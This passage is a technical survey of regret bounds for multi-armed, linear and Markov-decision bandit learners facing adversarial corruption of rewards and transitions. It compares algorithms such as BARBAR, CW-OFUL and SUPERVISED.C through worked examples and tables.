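If ρ is larger, the adversary has used more corruption. Hiding an arm's gap Δ throughout an epoch of N rounds takes about ΔN units of corruption. In the next epoch, the learner may pull that arm about 4N times and lose Δ each time. The total loss of about 4ΔN is roughly four times the corruption, regardless of Δ. A wrong choice lasts for about one epoch here, whereas in the race it lasts until a much slower layer catches up.

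### Where the factor K comes from

The calculation above is for one arm, but an adversary that lowers the best arm's rewards shrinks the estimated gaps of all the other arms at once. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR's regret is of order KC. One arm always gives reward 1 and the rest give 0. After a few clean epochs, nearly all pulls go to the good arm. The adversary then sets that arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch of C rounds, after which all K arms look equally good and have the smallest estimated gap the algorithm allows. In the next epoch each arm gets about 4C pulls, so the epoch lasts about 4KC rounds instead of 4C. With ten arms, pulls of the nine bad arms in that epoch add about 36C to the regret.

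The learner recovers right after that, since the long epoch contains only clean rewards. All the damage comes from the length of that epoch, which the adversary controlled.

A weak adversary can force any learner to lose order C, which leaves a gap of a factor K between the lower and upper bounds. Gupta and colleagues posed closing this gap as an open question. They could remove the factor for a learner with extra knowledge, such as the budget, the smallest gap between arms or the best mean μ*. The case where corruption is confined to the first C rounds is also easy. Ordinary elimination then loses only order C, up to logarithms, if it restarts at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it does not need to know C.

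Most of the solution already appears in the case of a known μ*, where the learner does not let an estimated gap fall by more than half from one epoch to the next. In *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, Xu and Li (2021) present CBARBAR, which uses the same rule without knowing μ* and adds some extra pulls of the arm that currently looks best. This rule keeps each epoch to at most four times the length of the one before. In the example above, the bad arms' estimated gaps would fall from nearly 1 to about ½, and each arm would get about 4λ pulls instead of 4C.

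If corruption in an epoch of length N makes an arm with gap Δ look much better than it is, then Δ is at most about 8C_m/N. The next epoch has at most 4N rounds, so all such arms together get at most 4N pulls in it. Their total regret is therefore at most about 32C_m, however many arms there are.

### High-probability bounds without K

Tsallis-INF also has no factor K on C, but its guarantee only bounds the average regret over runs. By mid-2021, there was also a bound without this factor that covers a single run of an agnostic learner. *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2021) proves a high-probability bound for linear bandits with a fixed action set. If each arm has its own coordinate and K is small compared with T, this bound becomes C + K·log²(T)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap.

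Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, obtain a bound of C + K/Δ up to logarithmic factors, also with high probability, and present it as the answer to Gupta and colleagues' question. They keep playing apparently bad arms with low probability and reactivate an arm when its new estimate contradicts the old one. Xu and Li state their theorem for average regret, but their argument holds on an event of probability at least 1 − δ, so it also gives a high-probability bound. Xu and Li's bound is the sharpest of the three because it sums 1/Δ(a) over the arms instead of using the smallest gap for every arm.

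Some later papers overlook this result. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, and Hu and Chen (2025) both present the removal of K as new. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still gives KC + Σ 1/Δ(a) as the sharpened bound.

Both the 2024 and the 2025 algorithm fix the epoch lengths in advance, so false rewards cannot lengthen them. Hu and Chen pull each apparently bad arm λ/Δ̂² times and give all remaining rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. If that arm is poor, the adversary must have used a matching amount of corruption to make it look good. Unlike BARBAR, their algorithm does not need T as an input. In exchange, the bound has an additional term K·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ)/Δ, and it is for average regret.

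The table below evaluates the bounds at K = 10 and C = 1,000, without constants and logarithms. In the last column, one gap is 0.01 and the other eight are 0.5.

| Algorithm | Bound | Nine gaps of 0.1 | Uneven gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR, 2019 | KC + Σ 1/Δ(a) | 10,090 | 10,116 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | C + K/Δ | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | C + K/Δ | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Xu and Li, 2021 | C + Σ 1/Δ(a) | 1,090 | 1,116 |
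| Ghaffari and colleagues, 2024 | C + K/Δ | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Hu and Chen, 2025 | C + Σ 1/Δ(a) + K/Δ | 1,190 | 2,116 |

Where a bound contains K/Δ, a single arm with a tiny gap raises it as much as if all ten arms had that gap.

Xu and Li also tested CBARBAR in simulations of ten million rounds, with λ lowered to 12. Their adversary swaps the means of the best arm and a worse one, either from the start or whenever the learner begins to favour the best arm, and they report the more damaging of the two attacks. With ten arms, average regret rose from 6,967 without corruption to 60,262 at C = 30,000, an increase of about 1.8 per unit of corruption. With 100 arms and larger gaps, it rose from 30,650 to 96,005, or about 2.2 per unit, so each unit did only slightly more harm with ten times as many arms. Without corruption, Tsallis-INF did far better, with a regret of 395 for ten arms, but with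 100 arms it took 41 seconds per run, compared with 2 for CBARBAR.

### The second logarithm

Much of that difference on clean data comes from the extra logarithm in the clean term of the bounds for BARBAR and its successors. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, remove it with the SAMBA algorithm, which stores only the current probability of each arm. A reward from the leading arm lowers the other arms' probabilities a little, and a reward from any other arm raises that arm's probability. Its average regret is of order K·log(T)/Δ + C/Δ.

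They call this asymptotically optimal, which is true only if one treats the gap Δ as a constant. The corruption term again divides C by Δ, so it is 10,000 in the example with gaps of 0.1, the same as BARBAR's, and would be 100,000 with gaps of 0.01. The step size must also stay below Δ/(μ* − Δ), but the learner knows neither Δ nor μ*.

Lee and colleagues prove that the second logarithm is unavoidable for any algorithm that also guarantees, with high probability, regret growing more slowly than T when an adversary picks all the rewards. BARBAR has no such guarantee, so their theorem does not explain its second logarithm.

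## Linear bandits: why corruption is amplified and how weighting stops it

In a multi-armed bandit, a false reward distorts only one arm's average, and the distortion shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. Widening each confidence interval by C/n was therefore enough. A linear bandit uses one estimate θ̂ for all actions, so a false reward for one action also changes the estimated rewards of others, including actions the learner has never played.

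### A false reward in a little-explored direction

Suppose the learner has played the action (1, 0) 10,000 times and the action (0.8, 0.6) once, and computes the least-squares estimate θ̂ of θ. If the adversary changes one of the 10,000 rewards by 1, the estimated reward of (1, 0) moves by 0.0001. If the adversary instead changes the single reward of (0.8, 0.6) by 1, the second coordinate of θ̂ moves by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. That coordinate is the estimated reward of the untried action (0, 1), so the estimate for (0, 1) moves by more than the change the adversary made.

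LinUCB measures how little it has explored a direction by the uncertainty ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. It uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to least squares, so the matrix V starts at λ times the identity. This softens the effect in the example but does not remove it. Write β for the radius of the confidence set, which multiplies the uncertainty in LinUCB's bonus. On clean data a radius of order √d is enough, ignoring logarithms. Corruption adds an error of up to

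Σᵢ |cᵢ|·‖xᵢ‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ C/√λ,

and the sum comes close to this limit when the adversary saves its budget for directions the learner hardly ever plays. With λ = 1, the radius has to grow to about √d + C.

The same radius applies in every direction. In a direction with n observations, the uncertainty is about 1/√n, so the interval widens by C/√n even where corruption can shift the estimate by only C/n. Over T rounds, C/√n adds up to order C√T, while C/n adds up to C·log T. In d dimensions the regret bound becomes d√T + C√(dT), which is multiplicative because C multiplies √T. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) also gives a term of order C√T for LinUCB, so that guarantee is useful only while C stays below √T.

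### How LinUCB loses √(CT)

Wei and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which LinUCB's regret is of order √(CT), however wide the learner makes its confidence set. Without a change to the algorithm, a better proof could therefore at best reduce the C√T term to order √(CT).

Each action in the example is a single number, θ is 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and there is no noise. In the first n rounds, the learner chooses between −1 and 1, and the adversary flips the sign of every reward. Each flip changes the reward by 2, so C = 2n. The adversary then stops, and the learner chooses between −ε and ε in all later rounds.

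Regression gives each observation an influence proportional to the square of its feature, so one early false reward counts as much as 1/ε² later clean ones, and θ̂ stays negative for about n/ε² more rounds. Widening the confidence set doesn't help, because −ε and ε get the same bonus and the learner chooses between them by the sign of θ̂. It picks −ε in each of these rounds and loses 2ε per round.

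With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the adversary corrupts n = 500 rounds. The most damaging ε is √(n/T), or about 0.022. At this value, one false reward outweighs 2,000 clean ones, and the estimate is still negative at the end of the run. The regret is about 1,000 from the corrupted rounds and 44,700 from the clean rounds, compared with 2,000 for √T + C.

The example depends on the action set changing over time. If the actions −1 and 1 had remained available, about 500 clean rounds would have corrected the estimate.

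### Exploring every direction on purpose

When the action set is fixed and finite, the learner can avoid leaving any direction underexplored. The robust phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) works in epochs that double in length.

1. At the start of an epoch with m planned pulls, the learner computes a mix of the surviving actions for which every action's squared uncertainty will be at most about 2d/m. Statisticians call such a mix an experimental design, and one with little more than order d different actions is enough.
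2. It plays each action in the mix in the planned proportion, but at least a minimum number of times.
3. It averages the rewards of each action and fits θ̂ to these averages, using no data from earlier epochs.
4. It drops every action whose estimated reward trails the best one by more than a threshold.

The threshold contains a corruption term of order d^(3/2)·C/m, which shrinks with m just as C/n shrinks with n for a single arm. Corruption therefore adds only order d^(3/2)·C to the regret in each epoch, however long the epoch is. The total regret is of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C·log T for K actions. In 2022, He et al. reduced the factor d^(3/2) to d.

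The constants in the printed algorithm are so large that, for d = 10 and C = 1,000, its threshold exceeds 2 until m reaches about 6.7 million. No two clean rewards in this model differ by more than 2, so the learner would normally eliminate nothing in a run of a million rounds.

Bogunovic and colleagues simulated a version of robust phased elimination that is not given C, with some practical changes, using 50 actions in five dimensions, 40,000 rounds and C = 150. Robust phased elimination, LinUCB and Thompson sampling ended with similar average regret. In the worst two of ten runs, however, regret kept growing in proportion to time under LinUCB and Thompson sampling, while it levelled off under robust phased elimination.

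If the action set changes every round, the learner cannot schedule repeated pulls of the same action, but sometimes it does not need to because the features vary enough by themselves. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner, which always plays the action with the highest estimated reward and never explores deliberately. When random perturbations of the features provide information in every direction, its regret is of order (√(dT) + C·log T)/λ₀, where λ₀ measures the information in the least-covered direction. They simulated the strongest attack with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and C = 50. Without perturbations, regret was still growing linearly at the end, while with large perturbations it was nearly flat. The guarantee does not help in the example of Wei and colleagues, because λ₀ is at most ε², or 0.0005, there and dividing by it makes the bound too large.

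### Weighting each observation by its uncertainty

He and colleagues removed the multiplicative term in 2022 without restricting the action sets. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, is a version of LinUCB that gives the observation in round t the weight

wₜ = min(1, α/‖xₜ‖_{V⁻¹}),

where α is a small threshold and V now accumulates wₜxₜxₜᵀ instead of xₜxₜᵀ. An observation counts in full if the learner has already explored its direction well, and for less the more uncertain the direction is. This looks backwards, since observations in unexplored directions carry the most information. They are also the ones through which a false reward does the most damage, and limiting the damage turns out to be worth the lost information.

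With the weight wₜ, a corruption cₜ contributes at most |cₜ|·wₜ·‖xₜ‖_{V⁻¹} to the error, and wₜ is chosen so that this is at most α|cₜ|. Later observations only make V larger, so the contribution cannot grow. Corruption therefore adds αC instead of C to the radius β, which is about √d + αC.

The learner's loss in a round is at most 2β‖xₜ‖_{V⁻¹}, so it remains to add up the uncertainties. The tool for this is the elliptical potential lemma, which states that

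Σₜ wₜ‖xₜ‖²_{V⁻¹} is at most of order d·log T.

The lemma holds because each observation multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + wₜ‖xₜ‖²_{V⁻¹}, and after T rounds the determinant is at most about T^d.

For the rounds with full weight, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the sum of squares into a plain sum of at most √(dT), ignoring logarithms. These rounds cost β√(dT). In a round with reduced weight, wₜ = α/‖xₜ‖_{V⁻¹}, so the uncertainty equals wₜ‖xₜ‖²_{V⁻¹}/α. Adding up gives at most d/α, and these rounds cost β·d/α. The regret is then of order

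(√d + αC)·(√(dT) + d/α) = d√T + αC√(dT) + d^(3/2)/α + dC.

A smaller α reduces the term αC√(dT) but raises d^(3/2)/α. With α = √d/C, the whole bound is of order d√T + dC.

If d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, α is about 0.0032 and the radius is 2√10, or about 6.3. The unweighted method's radius is about 1,003. Here √(dT) and d/α are both about 3,162, so the full-weight and reduced-weight rounds each contribute about 20,000 to the regret bound, for a total of 40,000. The unweighted method's bound is 1,003 × 3,162, or about 3.2 million, which is vacuous.

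The weights can stay very small for a long time. With λ = 1 and actions of length 1, the first observation in a new direction has a weight of 0.003. If the learner spreads its pulls evenly over ten orthogonal directions, the weights reach only about one half after a million rounds.

In the one-dimensional example, α is 1/C = 0.001. The 500 false rewards each get a weight of about 0.001, and their total weight is about 0.56 instead of 500. The clean rewards that follow have smaller features, so the learner is less uncertain about them and gives them weights of about 0.06. The clean rewards outweigh the false ones after roughly 18,600 rounds instead of a million. The total regret is about 1,830, compared with 45,700 without weights.

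He and colleagues also prove a regret bound of d²/Δ + dC, up to logarithms, when every suboptimal action in every round is worse than the best one by at least Δ. The corruption term does not depend on Δ, as in a multi-armed bandit. They compare this with the bound of d^(5/2)·C/Δ + d⁶/Δ² that Li, Lou and Shan proved in 2019 for fixed polyhedral action sets. For d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the newer bound is 11,000 and the older one is above 100 million.

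### A loss of order dC is unavoidable

A strong adversary can force the remaining factor d. Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2020 that for every d there is a problem with d actions in which any learner, even one that knows C, has regret of order dC with probability at least one half.

Orthogonal actions show where the factor of d comes from. If the actions are the d coordinate vectors, pulling one gives no information about the others, so the problem is an ordinary bandit with d arms. The earlier argument, in which the adversary hides the good arm's reward, then applies with K = d and gives regret of order dC.

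No learner can guarantee regret below order d√T on clean data, so the bound of He and colleagues is optimal up to logarithmic factors against a strong adversary. The linear structure also keeps the factor in front of C small. For a platform with a million ads and ten features per ad, that factor is ten, but it would be a million if each ad were treated as a separate arm.

### What the adversary gains by seeing the action

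A weak adversary does less damage per unit of budget than a strong one. For linear bandits with a fixed action set, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that the best possible corruption term is √d·C∞ against a weak adversary and dC against a strong one.

Their algorithm is another phased elimination, but the learner draws every action independently from the experimental design instead of playing each one a planned number of times. Let G be the average of aaᵀ over the design. If the learner draws action a in an epoch of m rounds, a corruption of size c in that round moves the estimated reward of action b by

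c·bᵀG⁻¹a / m.

The design guarantees that aᵀG⁻¹a is at most d for every action, so bᵀG⁻¹a can be as large as d but no larger. A strong adversary sees a and can save its budget for the draws where this factor is close to d. A weak adversary commits before the draw, so its corruption is amplified only by the factor's average size. The factor's mean square is bᵀG⁻¹b, which is at most d, so its average size is at most √d.

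With ten orthogonal actions, the factor is 10 when the learner draws b and 0 otherwise. A strong adversary corrupts only the draws of b and gets a factor of 10 each time, while a weak adversary gets 1 on average. Randomisation therefore removes the weak adversary's amplification completely, as in the multi-armed bounds without a factor K. A factor of √d is necessary only when there are many more actions than dimensions, where a 2020 lower bound by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz implies it.

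The improvement comes from the random draws, not the design. Against a deterministic learner, a weak adversary can make C∞ equal to C, so the lower bound of order dC applies. CW-OFUL is such a learner, because it always plays the action with the highest upper limit. A deterministic learner can achieve a factor of √d only with a larger measure of corruption. Liu and colleagues obtain this factor for the root-mean-square measure on the chosen action, using an algorithm that Takemura and colleagues published in 2021.

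The table evaluates the bounds for d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and a budget of 1,000, without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Adversary | Action sets | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB with radius √d + C | strong | changing | d√T + C√(dT) | 3,172,000 (vacuous) |
| Robust phased elimination, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020 | strong | fixed, finite | √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C | 34,800 |
| CW-OFUL, He and colleagues, 2022 | strong | changing | d√T + dC | 20,000 |
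| Randomised phased elimination, Liu and colleagues, 2024 | weak | fixed | d√T + √d·C∞ | 13,200 |

For changing action sets and a weak adversary, the best upper bound in 2024 was still CW-OFUL's d√T + d·C∞, while the lower bound was d√T + √d·C∞. Liu and colleagues left this gap open.

### When the true rewards are adversarial too

All of these results assume a fixed θ. In adversarial linear bandits, an adversary picks a new vector θₜ in every round, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed action under these vectors. Corruption also falsifies the learner's observations of the rewards that θₜ generates. Liu and colleagues introduced this combination in 2024. Against a weak adversary they obtained d√T + √d·C∞, the same rate as for a fixed θ. Against a strong one they obtained √(d³T) + dC, where the clean term is too large by a factor of √d. They asked whether d√T + dC was possible,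 and Di and Gu proved in October 2026 that it is.

Because θₜ keeps changing, the learner must estimate the current reward of every action from a single observation. With orthogonal actions, it divides the observed reward by the probability of the action it drew, as Tsallis-INF does. If that probability was 1/1,000, the observed reward is multiplied by 1,000. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the rare action and then lower its reward by 1, which lowers the action's estimated total by 1,000. Ten such changes lower the total by 10,000. A weak adversary would have to corrupt about 10,000 rounds for the same effect, because it does not know when the learner will draw the action.

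If the actions are not orthogonal, a false reward for a rarely played action can also badly distort the estimates for actions that the learner plays all the time.

Liu and colleagues avoid extreme multipliers by sampling from a more concentrated distribution, but this requires them to work in about d² dimensions, which causes the extra √d. Di and Gu keep the original actions and give each action i a radius rᵢ, which never decreases. Their estimator divides by the radius of the action drawn, so one unit of corruption moves the estimate for action i by at most 3rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew. The whole budget C moves it by at most 3C·rᵢ.

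The radii keep the error away from frequently played actions, whose radii are small, and let the learner judge how wrong each estimate might be. They do not make a rare action's own estimate more reliable. With orthogonal actions, rᵢ must be at least 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i, so the multiplier of 1,000 remains. The learner then adds 3C·rᵢ, plus an allowance for chance, to the estimated total of action i. This is optimism again, since it allows for the possibility that the adversary has made the action look worse than it is.

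These bonuses can make the learner play bad actions, but they add little regret in total. The regret they add in each round is of order C·Σᵢ pᵢ·(increase in rᵢ), so a large increase for a rarely played action adds little. If an action's probability falls from ½ to 1/1,000 and its radius is 1/pᵢ, these products add up to at most ln 500, or about 6.2, even though the radius rises to 1,000. Over all directions, the sum is of order d·log(dT), so the corruption term is of order dC·log(dT).

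For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithms. The theorem shows how regret scales, but its constants are so large that the bound is nearly trivial for short runs. With d = 10, K = 100, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is about 1.9 million even without corruption, and regret in this model cannot exceed 2 million.

For an infinite action set, Di and Gu run the algorithm on a fine grid of actions. The grid adds little regret because the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions K, and the resulting bound is d√T + dC. But the computation is very large, since the grid can have about 10⁶³ points for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. No efficient algorithm with this rate was yet known for general action sets. The polynomial-time method of Liu and colleagues has a bound of d³√T + d^(5/2)·C, and for the same values the corruption-free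 term alone is 1,000,000, which equals T.

### Curved reward functions and heavy-tailed noise

A click probability must stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot be a linear function of arbitrary features. Generalized linear models pass ⟨θ, x⟩ through a fixed curve, such as the logistic function, to get the mean reward, here the click probability. The curve adds another source of amplification. With the logistic function, raising the observed click rate from 50% to 51% changes the implied value of ⟨θ, x⟩ by 0.04, while raising it from 1% to 2% changes it by 0.70. False clicks on an unpopular ad therefore distort the estimate of θ far more than the same number on a popular one.

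*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) studies corruption in this model when the noise level also varies between rounds. Researchers have also extended uncertainty weighting to dueling bandits, where the learner sees only which of two actions won a comparison; Di and Gu date this to 2025.

Clipping implausible rewards is another protection, but heavy-tailed noise removes it because an extreme value is no longer a sign of tampering. Tani and Futami report that most work on corrupted linear contextual bandits assumes light-tailed noise, and that a 2025 result for generalized linear bandits with both corruption and heavy tails requires finite variance. Their March 2026 bound also covers infinite variance, but in that case the factor multiplying C grows with T, as calculated earlier.

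### Model errors that grow with the gap

A bound in terms of C also covers a learner whose linear model is wrong, if the model's error for each action is at most ρ times that action's gap. However, the algorithm needs a corruption budget as input, and the total corruption here is the model error summed over actions the learner has not yet chosen. The earlier sketch of this argument left out this difficulty.

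Suppose the algorithm guarantees regret of at most a√T + bC′ as long as the total error stays below the budget C′. The learner can set C′ = (a/b)√T without knowing ρ. While the error so far is below C′, the regret is at most 2a√T. The error is at most ρ times the regret, so it is at most 2aρ√T. If ρ is below 1/(2b), this is less than C′, so the error never reaches the budget. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires ρ to be at most 1/(4b), partly because the regret in the true environment differs slightly from the regret in the linear one, and gives a bound of about 6a√T.

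The factor b determines how wrong the model may be. For linear bandits it is of order d·log T, or about 138 for d = 10 and a million rounds, so ρ can be at most about 0.2%, ignoring constants. The specialised algorithm of Liu and colleagues allows ρ of order 1/√d, or about 30% for the same d, again ignoring constants. They also proved that no algorithm can allow a noticeably larger ρ, which refuted a 2023 conjecture that a constant ρ would be harmless in any dimension.

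The reduction also gave the first guarantee of this kind for linear MDPs. It requires that, for every policy π, the model's expected total error along π's trajectory is at most ρ(V* − V^π). The transitions may therefore be far from linear in parts of the MDP that only bad policies visit. For ρ up to order 1/(dH), ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order √(d³H²T).

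## Corrupted transitions in Markov decision processes

In an MDP, a false reward changes the learner's estimate for one action in one state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one false reward moves an average over n visits by at most 1/n. A false next state can move that average by up to H/n, because the reported state can have any value from 0 to H. The error then spreads to earlier states, since the learner computes their values from the values of the states they lead to.

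False transitions also determine which data the learner collects. Suppose a large reward lies at the end of a corridor, and one action at the first step leads into it. An adversary that diverts the learner whenever it takes this action falsifies only one step per episode, but the learner collects no data from the rest of the corridor. If the adversary falsified the corridor's rewards instead, the learner would still learn the corridor's transitions, and genuine rewards could later correct its reward estimates.

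### When the adversary controls every transition

If an adversary changes the rewards in every episode but leaves the transitions alone, the policy that is best for the average rewards is also the best fixed policy for the whole run. When the transitions change, however, a policy's value under the average transitions can differ from its average value over the episodes. Suppose that in half of the episodes the first step leads to state x and x leads to a reward, while in the other half the first step leads elsewhere and x does not lead to the reward. The learner then gets the reward in half of the episodes. Under the average transition function, it would reach x with probability ½ and go from x to the reward with probability ½, so it would get the reward with probability only ¼.

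In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trace the corruption term in earlier regret bounds to this mismatch and show that the best policy may need to use past states. In their example, one transition function governs three of five episodes and another governs the other two. The last state looks the same under both, but the right action there differs. The best policy that uses only the current state chooses the wrong action in two of the five episodes, while one that also uses the previous state can always choose correctly, because that state reveals which transition function is in force.

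Learning with arbitrary transitions is hard in two ways. Abbasi-Yadkori and coauthors showed in 2013 that regret growing more slowly than T is computationally hard to achieve, even when the learner sees all the losses after each episode. The 2021 lower bound of order min{T, √(2ᴴT)} then showed that unlimited computing power would not remove the exponential factor. Wang, Ji and colleagues determine the exact rate for learners that must compete with policies that have a memory. Up to logarithms it is

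min{T, √((SA)ᴴT)},

where S is the number of states at each step. The factor (SA)ᴴ has a simple interpretation. A policy with a memory can respond differently to each of about Sᴴ sequences of states, and one episode tests only one of Aᴴ sequences of actions.

The algorithm reaches this rate without estimating transitions. After each episode, it divides the total loss by the probability with which it chose that whole sequence of actions, and assigns the result to the path it followed. It needs no corruption budget, but it keeps one number for every possible path, so it can run only on tiny problems.

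The rate is sublinear only in extremely long runs. The lower bound is of order T until the number of episodes T exceeds about 4(SA)ᴴ·log T. With two states and two actions per step and H = 10 steps, this threshold is about 76 million episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions and the same H, it is more than 10³⁰.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (February 2026) studies episodes in which only some steps have adversarial transitions. A corruption budget describes this case poorly. An adversary that controls one step in every episode can change that step's transition distribution by up to 2 in L1 distance, for a total of up to 2T over T episodes. A regret bound of √T plus the budget is then linear in T, even though the other H − 1 steps of each episode are uncorrupted.

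Ideally, the exponent would depend on the number of adversarial steps, m, instead of on H. It cannot be smaller than m in general, because m adversarial steps in a row include the fully adversarial problem with horizon m as a special case. For m = 2, with 100 states and 10 actions, the lower bound of Wang, Ji and colleagues is therefore still linear for about the first 70 million episodes, which is a large number but far smaller than 10³⁰.

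### Why elimination fails before any attack

The methods that protect a bandit learner do not transfer directly to MDPs, even when the corruption budget is small. Lykouris and colleagues use a combination lock to prove that naive elimination has exponential regret. In this MDP, the learner earns a reward of 1 only by taking H correct actions in a row, and any wrong action leads to a dead end.

In an otherwise identical lock that never gives a reward, all actions are equally good, so a learner with valid confidence intervals must keep them all. The learner cannot tell this lock from the original until it has played the whole combination once, so until then it must also keep every action in the original and continue choosing at random.

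The resulting theorem gives regret of at least T/8 for every T up to Aᴴ/4. With ten actions and ten steps, this means linear regret for 2.5 billion episodes on clean data. Optimistic learners avoid this because their bonuses lead them to try new actions. A robust method for MDPs therefore has to explore optimistically while preventing a few false episodes from misleading it permanently.

### A larger bonus for every state–action pair

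If the learner knows C, the solution resembles the one for a single arm. Let C be the number of corrupted episodes, and let n be the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s. A corrupted episode can contain this pair at most H times, so at most CH of the n records are false. Each false record moves the average of "reward plus value of the next state" by at most about H/n. The total error is therefore at most about CH²/n, and Lykouris and colleagues add this amount to the usual bonus:

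b(s, a) = min{H, 2H√(2L/n) + CH²/n},

where L is a logarithm. The learner then computes values backward from the last step, adding the bonus at every pair, and follows the policy with the highest result.

The regret bound follows in three steps.

1. The bonuses cover all errors, so the computed value V̄ is at least V*. The loss V* − V^π in an episode is then at most V̄ − V^π.
2. This difference is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses at the pairs the learner visits, apart from lower-order terms.
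3. Over the whole run, the corruption part of the bonus at one pair adds up to CH²·(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), or about CH²·log T. There are SA pairs, so corruption adds order SAC, ignoring logarithms and powers of H.

The clean part adds up to √(SAT), and estimating the probabilities of S next states adds S²A. The regret is of order

√(SAT) + S²A + SAC.

As for a single arm, C does not multiply √T. The algorithm is also efficient, since it never has to enumerate policies.

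The powers of H matter in practice. Suppose there are 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, and the learner visits the 1,000 state-action pairs equally often over a million episodes. Each pair gets 10,000 visits, so the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/10,000 for each pair is about 9.8. One corrupted episode then adds about 980,000 to the sum of the bonuses, nearly a tenth of the largest possible regret.

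A learner that does not know C can run the same method with a guess for C. Lykouris and colleagues suggest √(T/(SA)), which keeps the corruption term no larger than √(SAT). This guess is about 32 in this example, and the guarantee holds as long as fewer episodes than that are corrupted. However, the wider bonuses add regret of order √(SAT) even if nobody attacks and the gaps are large enough for logarithmic regret.

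### Supervised layers

SUPERVISED.C, the main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, keeps the logarithmic regret without taking C as an input. The work dates from 2019, and the journal version appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025. The algorithm adapts the multi-layer race for bandits. Layer ℓ receives roughly one episode in 2^ℓ, so little corruption reaches the higher layers.

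In a bandit, a slow layer can correct a fast one by pulling the same arms. In an MDP, the two may follow different policies and visit different states, so the slow layer may have no data on the states where the fast layer makes its mistakes. Lykouris and colleagues therefore let the algorithm switch layers during an episode. Each episode starts in the fastest layer. At every step, the algorithm switches from the current layer ℓ to a slower layer n with probability 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH), and the episode's data go to the last layer used. A slow layer thus sometimes takes over in a state that a fast layer reached, and learns that state's true value.

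The slow layers must also be able to rule out actions for the fast ones. For each state and step, a layer computes an upper and a lower limit on the value of every action. If one action's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the next faster layer may not use the first action in that episode. Each layer chooses optimistically among the remaining actions, which avoids the problem with the combination lock. Each layer also computes a second set of limits from all layers' data, with a bonus that allows for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, and uses whichever limit is tighter.

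With high probability, the regret is at most of order

(1 + C)·min{√(SAT), G} + S²AC + SAC²,

again without logarithms and powers of H. G is the gap complexity, which adds up H/Δ(s, a) over the suboptimal pairs and also includes a term for the optimal ones. On clean data the regret is therefore logarithmic in T when the gaps are large. C multiplies the first term because a trusted layer takes over from a given state only about once in CH opportunities. The proof converts the trusted layer's accuracy into a bound for the fast layers, and that conversion multiplies everything by about C, including the term SAC from the wider bonuses.

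According to the paper, the algorithm has no advantage over the simple guess of √(T/(SA)) if only worst-case regret matters and C grows as a power of T. The algorithm is better when C is small and the gaps are large. The bound in the full theorem also contains a large term, H⁶S²AC, which is 10¹¹ for one corrupted episode with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. Regret cannot exceed 10 per episode in this example, so the bound is vacuous for runs shorter than ten billion episodes.

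### Policies as arms

In 2021, Chen and colleagues removed the product of C and √T from the regret bound with BARBAR-RL, a version of the bandit algorithm BARBAR that treats each policy as an arm. Trying each of the A^(SH) policies separately would take far too many episodes, so the algorithm has to evaluate many policies on the same data.

The algorithm keeps a list of recorded rewards and next states for every state–action pair. To evaluate a policy, it simulates episodes by drawing unused records from these lists. If a list runs out too often, the algorithm plays that policy in the real environment and adds the new records, which roughly doubles the length of that list. Reaching accuracy ε therefore requires real episodes for only about SA·log(H²SA/ε) policies, and the total number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

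Chen and colleagues keep separate budgets C_R for rewards and C_P for transitions. If the algorithm simulates F episodes per policy, its estimate of the policy's value is off by at most

7ε + (H·C_P + C_R)/F

with high probability. A unit of transition corruption thus counts H times as much as a unit of reward corruption, as one would expect from the value of a false next state.

False transitions can also make the lists run out when they should not. If the evaluation takes more episodes than it would on clean data, the learner concludes that C_P was large, discards the data and starts again. Without factors of S, A and H, the regret against a weak adversary is of order

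min{√T, 1/Δ} + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R),

where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the next best one. If the adversary changes only rewards, C_P is zero and the corruption term is linear in C_R.

The quadratic part comes from a two-stage attack. In one epoch, the adversary changes the transitions enough to spoil the estimates but not enough to trigger a restart. In the next epoch, it forces repeated restarts, and each time the learner repeats the epoch with the same spoiled estimates, unable to correct them.

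A strong adversary sees the chosen policy before deciding what to corrupt, so sampling policies at random does not protect the learner. For this case, Chen and colleagues give a companion algorithm that permanently eliminates policies, using confidence intervals wide enough to withstand corruption of order √(HT). Its regret is of order √T + C_R² + C_P², so here even the reward corruption is squared.

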